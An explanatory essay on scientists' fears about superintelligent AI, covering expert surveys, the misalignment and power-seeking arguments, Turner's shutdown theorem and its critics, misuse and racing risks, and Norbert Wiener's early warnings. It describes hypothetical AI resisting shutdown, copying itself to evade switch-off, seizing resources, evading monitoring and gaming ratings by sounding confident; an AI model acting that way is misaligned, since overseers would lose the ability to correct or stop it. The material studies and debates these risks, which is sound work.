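# Why some scientists fear superintelligent AI, and whether the fear is fictional or human-centred

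## What do scientists fear from superintelligent AI, and how many fear it?

Superintelligence means an AI system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field that matters. It remains hypothetical, and researchers have not agreed on a technical threshold for it. Several large companies are nonetheless trying to build it, and many of the scientists who make or study AI say it could endanger humanity. Critics answer that the fear comes from science fiction, attributes human drives to machines, or reflects a conviction that human intelligence must remain superior. The disagreement is at least a decade old. Müller and Bostrom (2016) noted in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, their report on a poll of experts, that some people worried about superintelligent AI arriving within a few decades while others ignored the subject or considered it science fiction.

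Where a fear comes from, whether it is correct, and whether it is morally respectable are separate questions. An engineer may have got the idea of a dangerous machine from a film and still be right about the danger. She may also be right but object to the danger for a reason others don't respect, such as a belief that only human lives count.

### The basic terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which billions of people survive but no longer have any say in what happens to them. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system in effect pursues and what its makers or users intended. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds human performance at most cognitive tasks.

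Misalignment is hard to rule out because of how developers make current models. People write the instructions in a conventional program, so an engineer who wants to know why it did something can look for the line responsible. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, consists mostly of billions of numbers. Developers start with random values, give the model a passage of text, measure how badly it predicts the next word, and use an algorithm to adjust the numbers to reduce the error. They repeat this over an enormous body of text, then train the model further by rewarding the answers and actions they want. Nobody writes the model's goals into it as a list that an engineer could consult. Developers have to infer those goals largely from the model's behaviour, which they can observe only in the situations they think to try. The *International Scientific Report on the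 Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) acknowledged that researchers could not explain in understandable terms how such models reach their outputs.

### Four different fears

"Fear of AI" covers at least four things. The most extreme is human extinction. Another is a loss of control that humanity survives, in which AI systems run the economy, the laboratories and the armies, and nobody can correct them or switch them off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats this as a possibility if future systems can evade monitoring, pursue long-term plans and resist shutdown. According to Outlook India, the report said in February 2026 that current systems lacked these abilities at the level such an outcome would require. The Washington State broadcaster TVW notes that there have since been reports of models breaking out of test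 environments and hacking real companies. Such incidents are far short of a permanent loss of control, but they make that assessment less reassuring.

People could also lose control without any such escape. AI Impacts, a research project that collects arguments about AI risk, lists the argument that if AI makes events move too fast for people to help choose the future, that future will probably be bad by human standards. It also lists a counterargument, that AI may speed up human participation too.

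*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) defines malicious use as individuals or groups intentionally using AI to cause harm. In these cases the AI does what its user wants, so solving misalignment would not help and might make things worse. Malicious use could also cause extinction, for example if a group used AI to design a sufficiently lethal virus.

The last fear is about human standing. People might remain safe, free and prosperous and still mind that they were no longer the best at anything they cared about. The title of *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) puts this worry next to the first one, and the word "just" implies that it is much less serious. The fear would remain even if a superintelligence were perfectly obedient. The accusation that worried scientists cannot bear to lose first place fits this fear best,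 but someone who does not share it may still hold the other three.

Two of the critics' charges, anthropomorphism and anthropocentrism, are often confused. Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human feelings, motives or drives to something that may lack them. It is a factual mistake if the system does lack them, as when someone says that an AI with nothing like resentment would resent its makers. Anthropocentrism treats human beings as the measure of intelligence or value. The sense that matters most here concerns value, as when someone says that a universe full of flourishing machines would be worthless because it contained no humans. Either can occur without the other. Better knowledge of how AI systems work could confirm or refute the charge of anthropomorphism, but no experiment on a machine would show whether human beings deserve a special place in ethics.

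### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest series of figures on how many researchers worry comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts has run it four times among people who publish at leading AI venues, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. It gathered answers for the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

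Surveys have changed how they ask researchers about this risk. In the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers divided their probability among five long-run outcomes of "high-level machine intelligence", from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines high-level machine intelligence as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The later question that commentators usually cite does not mention that threshold. It asks for the probability of future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human ...". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the wording and the 2023 answers. The 2024 answers appear in Portfolio's *Nem csak a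 techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a detailed Hungarian press account.

| Round | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (352 respondents) | "Extremely bad" long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence | 5% | – |
| 2023 (1,321 answers to this question) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| December 2024 (1,580 respondents to the whole survey) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 10% | 18.3% |

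The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers give very high answers. In the 2024 round, 26% of researchers put the chance at a quarter or more.

Concern grew only modestly between the two rounds, although the median doubled from 5% to 10%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them say 10% or higher. In 2024, 51% did so across three versions of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) puts the 2023 share between 38% and 51%, depending on the version, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that the median on one version had already reached 10% that year. The mean rose by only about two points between the rounds.

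In November 2026 Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns against building superintelligence with present methods, told TVW that the median researcher in these surveys saw "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The number is right, but he described the outcome slightly wrongly. Respondents were judging extinction together with severe and permanent disempowerment, so an unknown part of their 10% covers futures in which people survive. The question didn't specify a cause, so the answers may include deliberate misuse as well as machines that escape control. The answers were nearly two years old when he quoted them.

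The respondents may not represent the field. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about one in ten, before it removed people it had invited by mistake. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 round. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If others declined for the same reason, the results overstate the worry. The results could also be biased in the other direction, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the team drew its list.

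Self-selection can change such figures greatly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to an adapted version of the same question before the event began. People who choose to attend such an event are a poor sample of any wider group.

### What researchers worry about more

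A researcher can give extinction a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about something else. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% said that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 77% said so of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% said so of powerful AI with badly set goals. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that let thousands of researchers state their concerns in their own words. According to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. That result is compatible with one-in-ten estimates of extinction, because asking researchers what concerns them most is different from asking how likely extinction is.

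Later polls gave similar results. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9% picked malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years. Another 28.2% chose structural effects such as the concentration of power, so misalignment ranked lower. Yet more than four in ten gave an AI-caused catastrophe this century a probability of at least 10%. The sample is small but recent. In a larger MIT study, 272 experts named their top three concerns among 24 risks. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that weapons and cyberattacks came first, though only 26.8% chose them.

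### From the 2023 statement to November 2026

Public warnings are older than the surveys. The 2016 questionnaire reproduced in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* already included an excerpt from a published argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about why highly advanced AI might pose a risk. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement for scientists and executives to sign. The signatories, including Bengio, declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the danger with "societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reproduces the text. The statement gives no probability or date, so people with very different expectations could sign it.

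By the autumn of 2026, some warnings included short timetables. In September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, later said there was a reasonable chance, within six months, of a mass-casualty disaster or the overthrow of the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls that timetable an outlier even among people who work on AI safety, most of whom think such extremes are more likely a few years off.

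The same article traces much of the new alarm to a 5 November report by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR's researchers concluded that AI development at Anthropic was moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI models were helping. Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted a statement that began "Superintelligence is arriving." TheWrap quotes much of it in *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Wang argued that models are already intelligent enough to surpass people in every field and lack only specialist know-how, "plumbing and experimentation". He found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to build a more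 capable successor, which then does the same. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote. In the passages TheWrap quotes, he discusses control and human agency but does not predict extinction.

Not all researchers share his confidence about the technology. In the October Cybernews poll, 69.6% of researchers thought that superintelligence would need a further breakthrough. Some scientists reject the premise that it is coming at all. Common Dreams quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who replied that "there is no risk superintelligence is coming" and said the danger came from the people who control the software. It also quotes the statistician Will Fithian, who agreed with the main point of Wang's essay but objected that Wang had said nothing about Meta slowing down.

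A Swedish newspaper found the same spread that autumn when it asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg answered 60 to 80%. Others called the evidence for a catastrophe very weak, and a third group thought too little was known to give an estimate.

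### What a probability of doom measures

People in the field call such a number a "p(doom)". It expresses how strongly someone expects a bad outcome. Unlike an insurer's estimate of house fires, it can't be based on how often the event has happened, because there is no record of past superintelligences.

The published estimates also cover different periods and conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* collects several from September 2026. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and set no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who expects governments to step in may give a low overall figure while agreeing with Williams about what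 happens if they don't.

The same researchers can give answers that are hard to reconcile. In the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, they put even odds on high-level machine intelligence by 2042, but gave 2098 as the even-odds date for machines being able to take over every occupation. The two milestones sound nearly the same, and Portfolio reports that the survey team could not fully explain the 56-year gap. If wording can shift a date that far, readers should not make much of the difference between a 5% and a 10% chance of catastrophe.

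Half of the 2024 survey respondents gave the worst outcomes at least one chance in ten, which makes it hard to argue that only a few eccentrics take the danger seriously. This doesn't show that the respondents are right, and individual estimates of the risk help little because they vary so widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, at less than 0.01%.

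## How could a machine without malice endanger humanity?

The main argument that AI could endanger humanity does not depend on a machine hating anyone. A company that dams a river drowns much of what lives in the valley, although it has nothing against the wildlife and only wants electricity. Worried scientists think a superintelligence could harm people in a similar way, as a side effect of pursuing something else. Their reasoning has four premises:

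1. AI systems could become so capable that people could not stop them or take back control.
2. A high level of intelligence does not guarantee any particular goals, so it does not guarantee good ones.
3. Training may leave a system with goals that its makers did not intend.
4. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that stays in operation and has plenty of resources.

If all four are true, a system with an unintended goal could have reasons to stop people from switching it off and to take resources that people need, and the ability to do both. Philosophers have written longer versions of this argument. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, sets out one by Joe Carlsmith, which covers the period to 2070. Carlsmith adds that developers will have strong incentives to build such systems, and that losing humanity's power to them would be a catastrophe. Someone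 can reject the argument by rejecting any of these claims.

A "goal" here is whatever a system's behaviour reliably brings about across many situations, so a chess program has the goal of checkmate whether or not it experiences anything. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that a considerable proportion tied the loss of control to states such as consciousness, self-awareness or moral feeling, a link they regard as highly speculative. The four premises do not require a machine to have any of these states.

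### Intelligence, goals and training

A superintelligence would by definition exceed the best humans at planning, persuasion and finding flaws in software, which would go a long way towards satisfying the first premise. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual account of how one might appear, which goes back to I. J. Good in 1965. In this account, recursive self-improvement soon makes an AI's capability grow faster than people can respond. But the premise doesn't depend on speed, because people could also gradually lose the ability to stop a system by building hospitals, banks and power grids around it. Superior ability doesn't guarantee victory either. A chess grandmaster who starts without a queen can lose to a decent club player, and a superintelligence confined to one well-guarded computer would start with few resources.

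The second premise, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any goal. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* illustrates this with an AI that is as clever as you like and wants only to make paperclips, dance the Macarena or reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. The idea is that intelligence helps an agent find means to its ends and predict what will happen, but does not determine what those ends are.

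The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, told El País in 2024 that she did not believe a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values". She may be right about a particular system, but a system could understand a value without caring about it, just as a poisoner can know a good deal about health without wanting to protect it. Thorstad points out that existing models reproduce a wide range of human moral judgments, so a superintelligence would probably understand that disempowering humanity is wrong. Whether it would act on that understanding depends on its motivation, which can't be inferred from its intelligence alone.

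However, the orthogonality thesis is only about which goals are possible, not how likely each one is. Developers try hard to make good goals more likely, so the argument also needs the third premise, that they may fail.

Developers could ask a machine for the wrong thing. Swoboda and colleagues use Stuart Russell's example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that he couldn't eat. A company that wants an assistant to solve customers' problems might train it by rewarding the answers that customers rate highly. But the ratings measure whether customers believe their problems are solved, so the assistant could raise them by sounding confident.

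Developers could also reward the right thing and still produce a system with the wrong goal. Thorstad distinguishes between what an agent is rewarded for in training and what it learns to pursue, which may differ. Suppose that in every training exercise, the same actions finish the task and please the supervisor. A system that aims to finish the task and one that aims to win approval would then behave identically and earn the same rewards. Developers could not tell them apart until a situation arose in which the two goals required different actions.

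An odd goal would not matter much if the machine pursued it only on a small scale. The fourth premise, instrumental convergence, is the claim that the same intermediate aims are useful for very different final goals. Steve Omohundro put forward a version in 2008, and Bostrom gave the best-known statement in 2012. Bostrom's list includes self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own mind, better technology and more resources. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who imagined a machine with the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The machine might turn the whole planet, including its people, into computing equipment to work on the proof, without bearing a grudge against anyone.

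### An agent with an off switch

A small example shows why self-preservation might not require an instinct for survival. An agent can let people switch it off, which leads to only one outcome, Off, or it can stay on and bring about whichever it prefers of three other outcomes, A, B and C. An observer who knows nothing about what the agent wants might treat all 24 possible rankings of the four outcomes as equally likely.

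Off comes first in six of the 24 rankings. In the other 18, A, B or C comes first, and the agent can get it only by staying on, so staying on is best in three cases out of four. The agent stays on because most of the outcomes are possible only if it does. It does not fear death or value its existence for its own sake in any of the rankings. If staying on led to 99 outcomes instead of three, it would be best in 99 cases out of 100.

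Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version in a paper finalized in 2021. They worked with Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for how each action leads from one state to the next. A reward function gives every state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing the actions that collect the most reward over time.

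They took any reward function and considered every way of reshuffling which states get which rewards, without assuming that every reward function is equally likely. Suppose one action leads to a certain set of possible long-run outcomes, and another leads to a set that contains a copy of the first, with different states in the same arrangement. According to the theorem, the action with the larger set is optimal for at least as many of the reshuffled reward functions as the other action is.

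The proof works by pairing rankings. In the small example, swapping Off and A in any ranking that puts Off first gives a ranking that puts A first, where staying on is best. Each of the six rankings that favour Off therefore has its own partner that favours staying on. The rankings that put B or C first also favour staying on, so most rankings favour staying on.

The paper also gives power a precise meaning, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state *s*, the formula is

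POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*\* is the most reward the agent can collect from that state onwards, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in that state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight later rewards get. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can settle permanently in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

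The theorem implies that an agent maximising its long-run average reward will tend not to settle in any one particular state if it could settle in others instead. Such agents therefore tend to avoid shutdown, a state they cannot leave. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions look nothing like the game's real scoring system, yet most favour escaping the ghosts, because a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of different outcomes.

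Turner and colleagues acknowledged limits to this result. They proved it for optimal policies, and real trained systems are rarely optimal. The proof also assumes that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent can see everything relevant, which is seldom true outside a game. They only conjectured that such agents would gather resources at others' expense, and they wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense disempowers anyone else.

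### What the critics of the theorem say

The three-in-four figure depends on the agent being able to choose between A, B and C if it stays on. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and grants, for the sake of argument, that her desires are a random sample of all possible desires. If Sia makes a single decision between two actions, her desires are equally likely to favour either, however complicated the consequences. So if staying on led to A, B or C by chance, it would be the better option only half the time.

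Gallow agrees that if one path gives Sia further choices later, she is more likely to take it. He also finds that she tends towards actions that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, towards keeping her present desires. He finds no general tendency towards gaining resources or improving her own mind. The preference for further choices also isn't the same as an urge to survive. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same decision again. Her random desires are much more likely to favour the roulette because it leads to more choices.

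He also warns against confusing "more likely than the alternatives" with "likely". People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either. Similarly, Sia could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be unlikely to do either.

Gallow considers keeping one's goals the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even that one, arguing that an agent does not fail to take the means to a goal merely by abandoning it. This argument is about what rationality requires, and a trained system might guard its goals even if it is not rationally required to.

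A simpler objection to assuming random goals is that nobody plans to choose an AI's goals at random. Gallow mentions this as a fair concern and sets it aside, while Thorstad develops it at length. He argues that what matters is how systems will behave given the choices their designers actually make. For example, an agent who meets an old lady might help her, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most reshufflings of the correct moral values would count against helping, but this gives no reason to expect an agent with even moderate morals to attack her.

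Thorstad shows that the count itself is fragile by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states. In this network, which he calls Dreamland, the agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Perhaps a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and treat them as one. In that case, the number of states was never a good guide to how agents would regard shutdown. If the agent does choose Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make it harmless.

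An AI might also harm people while gathering resources. Thorstad examines an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent moves resources between regions of a universe. If the agent is indifferent to the region where humans live, it will strip that region whenever doing so yields a net gain in resources. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, since he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. His solution is for designers to make the agent give the human region a large weight. Nobody can set that weight directly in a real system, so the solution works only if training can reliably produce concern for people.

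Even an agent that wants power may not want very much of it. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power doesn't necessarily obliterate its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them. The argument that humanity would lose everything because power is useful therefore has to assume agents that would sacrifice almost anything for power, and the theorems don't show that agents would be like this.

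### What survives the criticism

The worried side doesn't need to assume that an AI's goals are drawn at random. Developers train AI systems to finish tasks, such as repairing software, running a business or proving a theorem, and switching a system off interrupts any of these. As Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The goals designers choose may therefore be exactly the ones that make staying on useful. This reply also answers Dreamland, because the number of kinds of sheep an agent could count makes no difference to whether it delivers the coffee.

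The reply applies to some goals more than others. Gallow describes a Sia who wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or redesigning her own mind would not help her, because it would delay the milk. But a system tasked with maximising a company's profits over twenty years could use almost any amount of money, information and computing power.

Developers can also reward a system for accepting shutdown, and the theorem doesn't imply that this must fail. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but add that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies that they have to argue for this difficulty rather than assume it. He is right, and only evidence about what training does to real systems can settle the matter. Researchers have begun to collect such evidence from current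 models. LeCun, however, denies that machines will have such drives in the first place.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that there is at least some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. The idea may predict little, because an observer who doesn't know an agent's goals often can't tell which of its options gives it more power. But he thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. If so, the worry about AI seeking power is weak for a chatbot but considerably stronger for a superintelligence.

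The three-in-four example shows that a system could have a reason to resist shutdown without any instinct for survival, which answers one common reason for dismissing the fear. It is not an estimate of how likely a real AI is to resist.

### Gorillas and their human neighbours

Russell and Bostrom both compare humanity's possible future to that of gorillas today. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival depends mostly on what people do. Farmers and loggers clear their forests, poachers kill them, and conservationists protect them. Hardly anyone involved hates gorillas. People gained this power by working together, using language, tools and planning, and the gorillas had no say in it.

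The comparison shows that one kind of creature can become dependent on another without losing a war or facing an enemy, and that physical strength is a poor defence against much greater ability. Both points count against the idea that a machine would need muscles or a desire for revenge to be dangerous.

Those who depend on a stronger party don't always come to a bad end. Mountain gorillas have become more numerous since the 1980s because some people decided to protect them. But they survive on small patches of land and only as long as the protection lasts, so it's debatable whether their case is encouraging. The outcome depends largely on how much the stronger side cares, a question that the dispute about goals left open.

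The two cases also differ greatly. People can design, train and test AI systems and decide whether to create them, while gorillas had no such control over humans. Evolution shaped humans through competition for food, territory and mates, while developers shape AI systems by rewarding them for being useful. People don't need gorillas for anything essential, but today's AI systems need people to make their chips and run their power stations. A clever human alone in the forest is no match for a gorilla. Human power comes from millions of people cooperating, so a fair comparison would be with a great many AI systems working together. This last difference is not reassuring, because a company that has built one capable system can run many copies of it.

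The analogy therefore supports only the first of the four premises, that a difference in ability can give one side control over the other's fate. It provides no evidence about what goals an AI would have.

### Dangers that need no rebellious machine

AI could also endanger humanity while doing what somebody wants, so a reader who rejects everything above about goals and power-seeking would still have reasons to worry.

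Weapons are the simplest case. Swoboda and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers repurposed a drug-discovery AI to search for poisons. It generated thousands of potential chemical weapons, some of them possibly deadlier than any known agent. Someone would still have had to make the substances and check that they worked, and chemical weapons don't spread from person to person. The greater worry is that similar methods could produce a pathogen that is more lethal, more contagious and harder to treat than natural ones. Language models could also let more people attempt an attack by guiding them through steps that used to require years of training.

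Races make such dangers harder to avoid. Suppose two firms each have a new model and would like six more months to test it. If both wait, neither loses ground, but if only one waits, the other takes its customers and investors. A firm that cares mostly about its position therefore does better by releasing early, whatever its rival does, so both release models they don't think are ready. States can face the same problem with military AI, where falling behind may mean defeat. This can happen even if nobody involved is reckless by temperament. Hendrycks and colleagues treat these races as a separate category of catastrophic risk, alongside malicious use and AI systems that escape control.

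AI could also put too much power in a few people's hands. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of other people, who can sometimes refuse. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A leader with an army of obedient machines, and obedient software in place of officials, would no longer have to worry about refusals. Making AI more obedient would not help prevent this or other malicious use. The academic literature has paid little attention to such questions. Bareis and colleagues found little discussion of infrastructure, politics and the power of large technology companies in the papers they reviewed.

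The slowest of these dangers could arise without a rebellious machine or a tyrant. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, each of which makes sense to whoever takes it. These systems serve human interests partly because voting and consumer choice give people some control over them, and partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have reasons to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content.

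As AI takes over more of the work, those reasons weaken. States funded by oil are a rough comparison, since their governments depend less on the goodwill of their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think that losses in one area would speed up losses in others. For example, people with less economic power have less political influence, which makes it harder for them to pass laws that would restore their economic power. The loss could become irreversible without anyone having decided on it.

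This is a forecast about institutions, and there is no precedent for an economy that barely needs people. Citizens might keep their votes and their property and use AI to defend both. How bad the result would be is also debatable. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three ways humans might lose power: machines might hold illegitimate power over them, humans might lose the ability to build flourishing lives, or humans might lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales argues that many of these losses would not be existential catastrophes. A comfortable future in which machines make the big decisions could be acceptable to someone who mainly wants people to live well, but not to someone who thinks people should govern themselves.

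Some critics suggest that if AI becomes dangerous only through human carelessness, greed or malice, society should work on those failings and needn't spend much on scenarios about superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues answer that scattered groups of researchers could each act sensibly and still create something dangerous when others combine their results. The critics could call that carelessness too, but then every accident with any technology would count as human failing, and the advice to reduce human failings would be too vague to act on.

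### Would people have many chances to intervene?

Other critics accept that a superintelligence might have harmful goals but argue that people would stop it in time. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, malevolent and tamperproof computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, then the head of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to wipe them out and would turn the computers off. He later partly changed his mind, and in 2023 he called AI an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use.

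The AI researcher Blake Richards and three colleagues argued in the magazine Noema in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy, chips and data centres, and so would want to preserve humanity, just as humans want to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. They said it could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and that people could change course many times before creating one. They conceded that an AI in control of weapons of mass destruction could kill very many people, but said that governments could refuse to build such systems.

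Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this as an argument about checkpoints. People decide whether to build a superintelligence, whether to give up control over the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to give it access to weapons, and whether to switch it off. If they can intervene at each point, they can prevent the catastrophe.

Some scientists have little confidence in checkpoints that come after a superintelligence exists. It could earn money on financial markets, persuade or impersonate people, and break into systems through unknown software flaws. It would expect people to try to switch it off and could copy itself elsewhere beforehand. Power grids and banks might also have come to depend on it so heavily that switching it off would cause chaos.

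This reply depends on Swoboda and colleagues' assumption that the system is already far better than people at everything relevant, from which it follows almost by definition that human precautions fail. Real systems would presumably be dangerous but still beatable for a time, and an off switch, limited internet access or a guarded data centre could make a difference then. Swoboda and colleagues also say little about physical limits. A hacker can steal money in seconds, but can't build a chip factory that way. The dependence on people that Richards and his colleagues describe would give people real leverage while it lasted, though it would also give a patient system a reason to cooperate until it no longer needed them.

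Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising, but it works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and agree not to build it. They doubt that people would do either. New models have shown abilities that their developers did not predict, and the tools for looking inside a model sometimes produce plausible but wrong explanations. Experts would therefore probably disagree about whether a particular model was too dangerous to build, and competition would reward the firms that took the optimistic view.

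As evidence they cite the open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. No leading company paused. This is only one case, and pausing would have required each firm to trust its rivals. It also came before any serious accident, so it doesn't show that firms or governments would refuse to stop after one. But it does count against the idea that having a chance to stop is enough, since the companies had that chance and carried on.

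The objection works better against some dangers than others. Making a biological weapon takes physical materials, so a firm that sells synthetic DNA can check its customers' orders even if no one controls the AI that helped design the weapon. A gradual loss of influence would give people more chances to intervene than any other scenario, perhaps thousands over decades. But each intervention would mean giving up a cheaper service or a faster decision to prevent a harm that no single step causes, and people would have less power to intervene as time went on.

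## What made particular scientists afraid?

Several scientists who accept some version of this argument have described how they came to it. Most had built or studied the technology for years before it frightened them. They usually gave their accounts after changing their minds, so the accounts are better evidence of what they feared than of what caused the fear.

### Norbert Wiener and the checkers program

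Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He was uneasy about the field early on. In a passage reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he wrote that those who had contributed to it stood in a moral position that was "to say the least, not very comfortable". In his 1956 autobiography, he described deciding to give up secrecy and make the dangers as widely known as he could.

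By 1960 Wiener was worried about machines that learn. Checkers programs of the time chose moves by adding up scores for features such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move. A learning program also reviewed its past games and adjusted the weight of each score to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) uses this example to argue against the popular belief that machines can produce only what people put into them, and that people can therefore always step in and correct them.

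Wiener feared that such machines would do what people asked for instead of what they wanted. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production months earlier. The danger was greater with military machines. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, because humanity would probably be gone before there were enough of them, so the machine would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of the country itself. Wiener wrote that people who can't interrupt a machine had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

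The other half of his fear was the speed of machines. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who can't stand up because his muscles, though they work, send back no information about where his limbs are. The operator might similarly have a working off switch but find out too late that he needed to use it.

Wiener's concerns don't depend on superintelligence. He expected the brain to remain better than machines at some level for a long time, and he thought a machine that was merely faster could still do great harm. The checkers program proves little, since it could beat its programmer at checkers but do nothing else. But the bottle factory illustrates the problem of badly chosen goals without relying on that program, and Russell later made the same point with King Midas.

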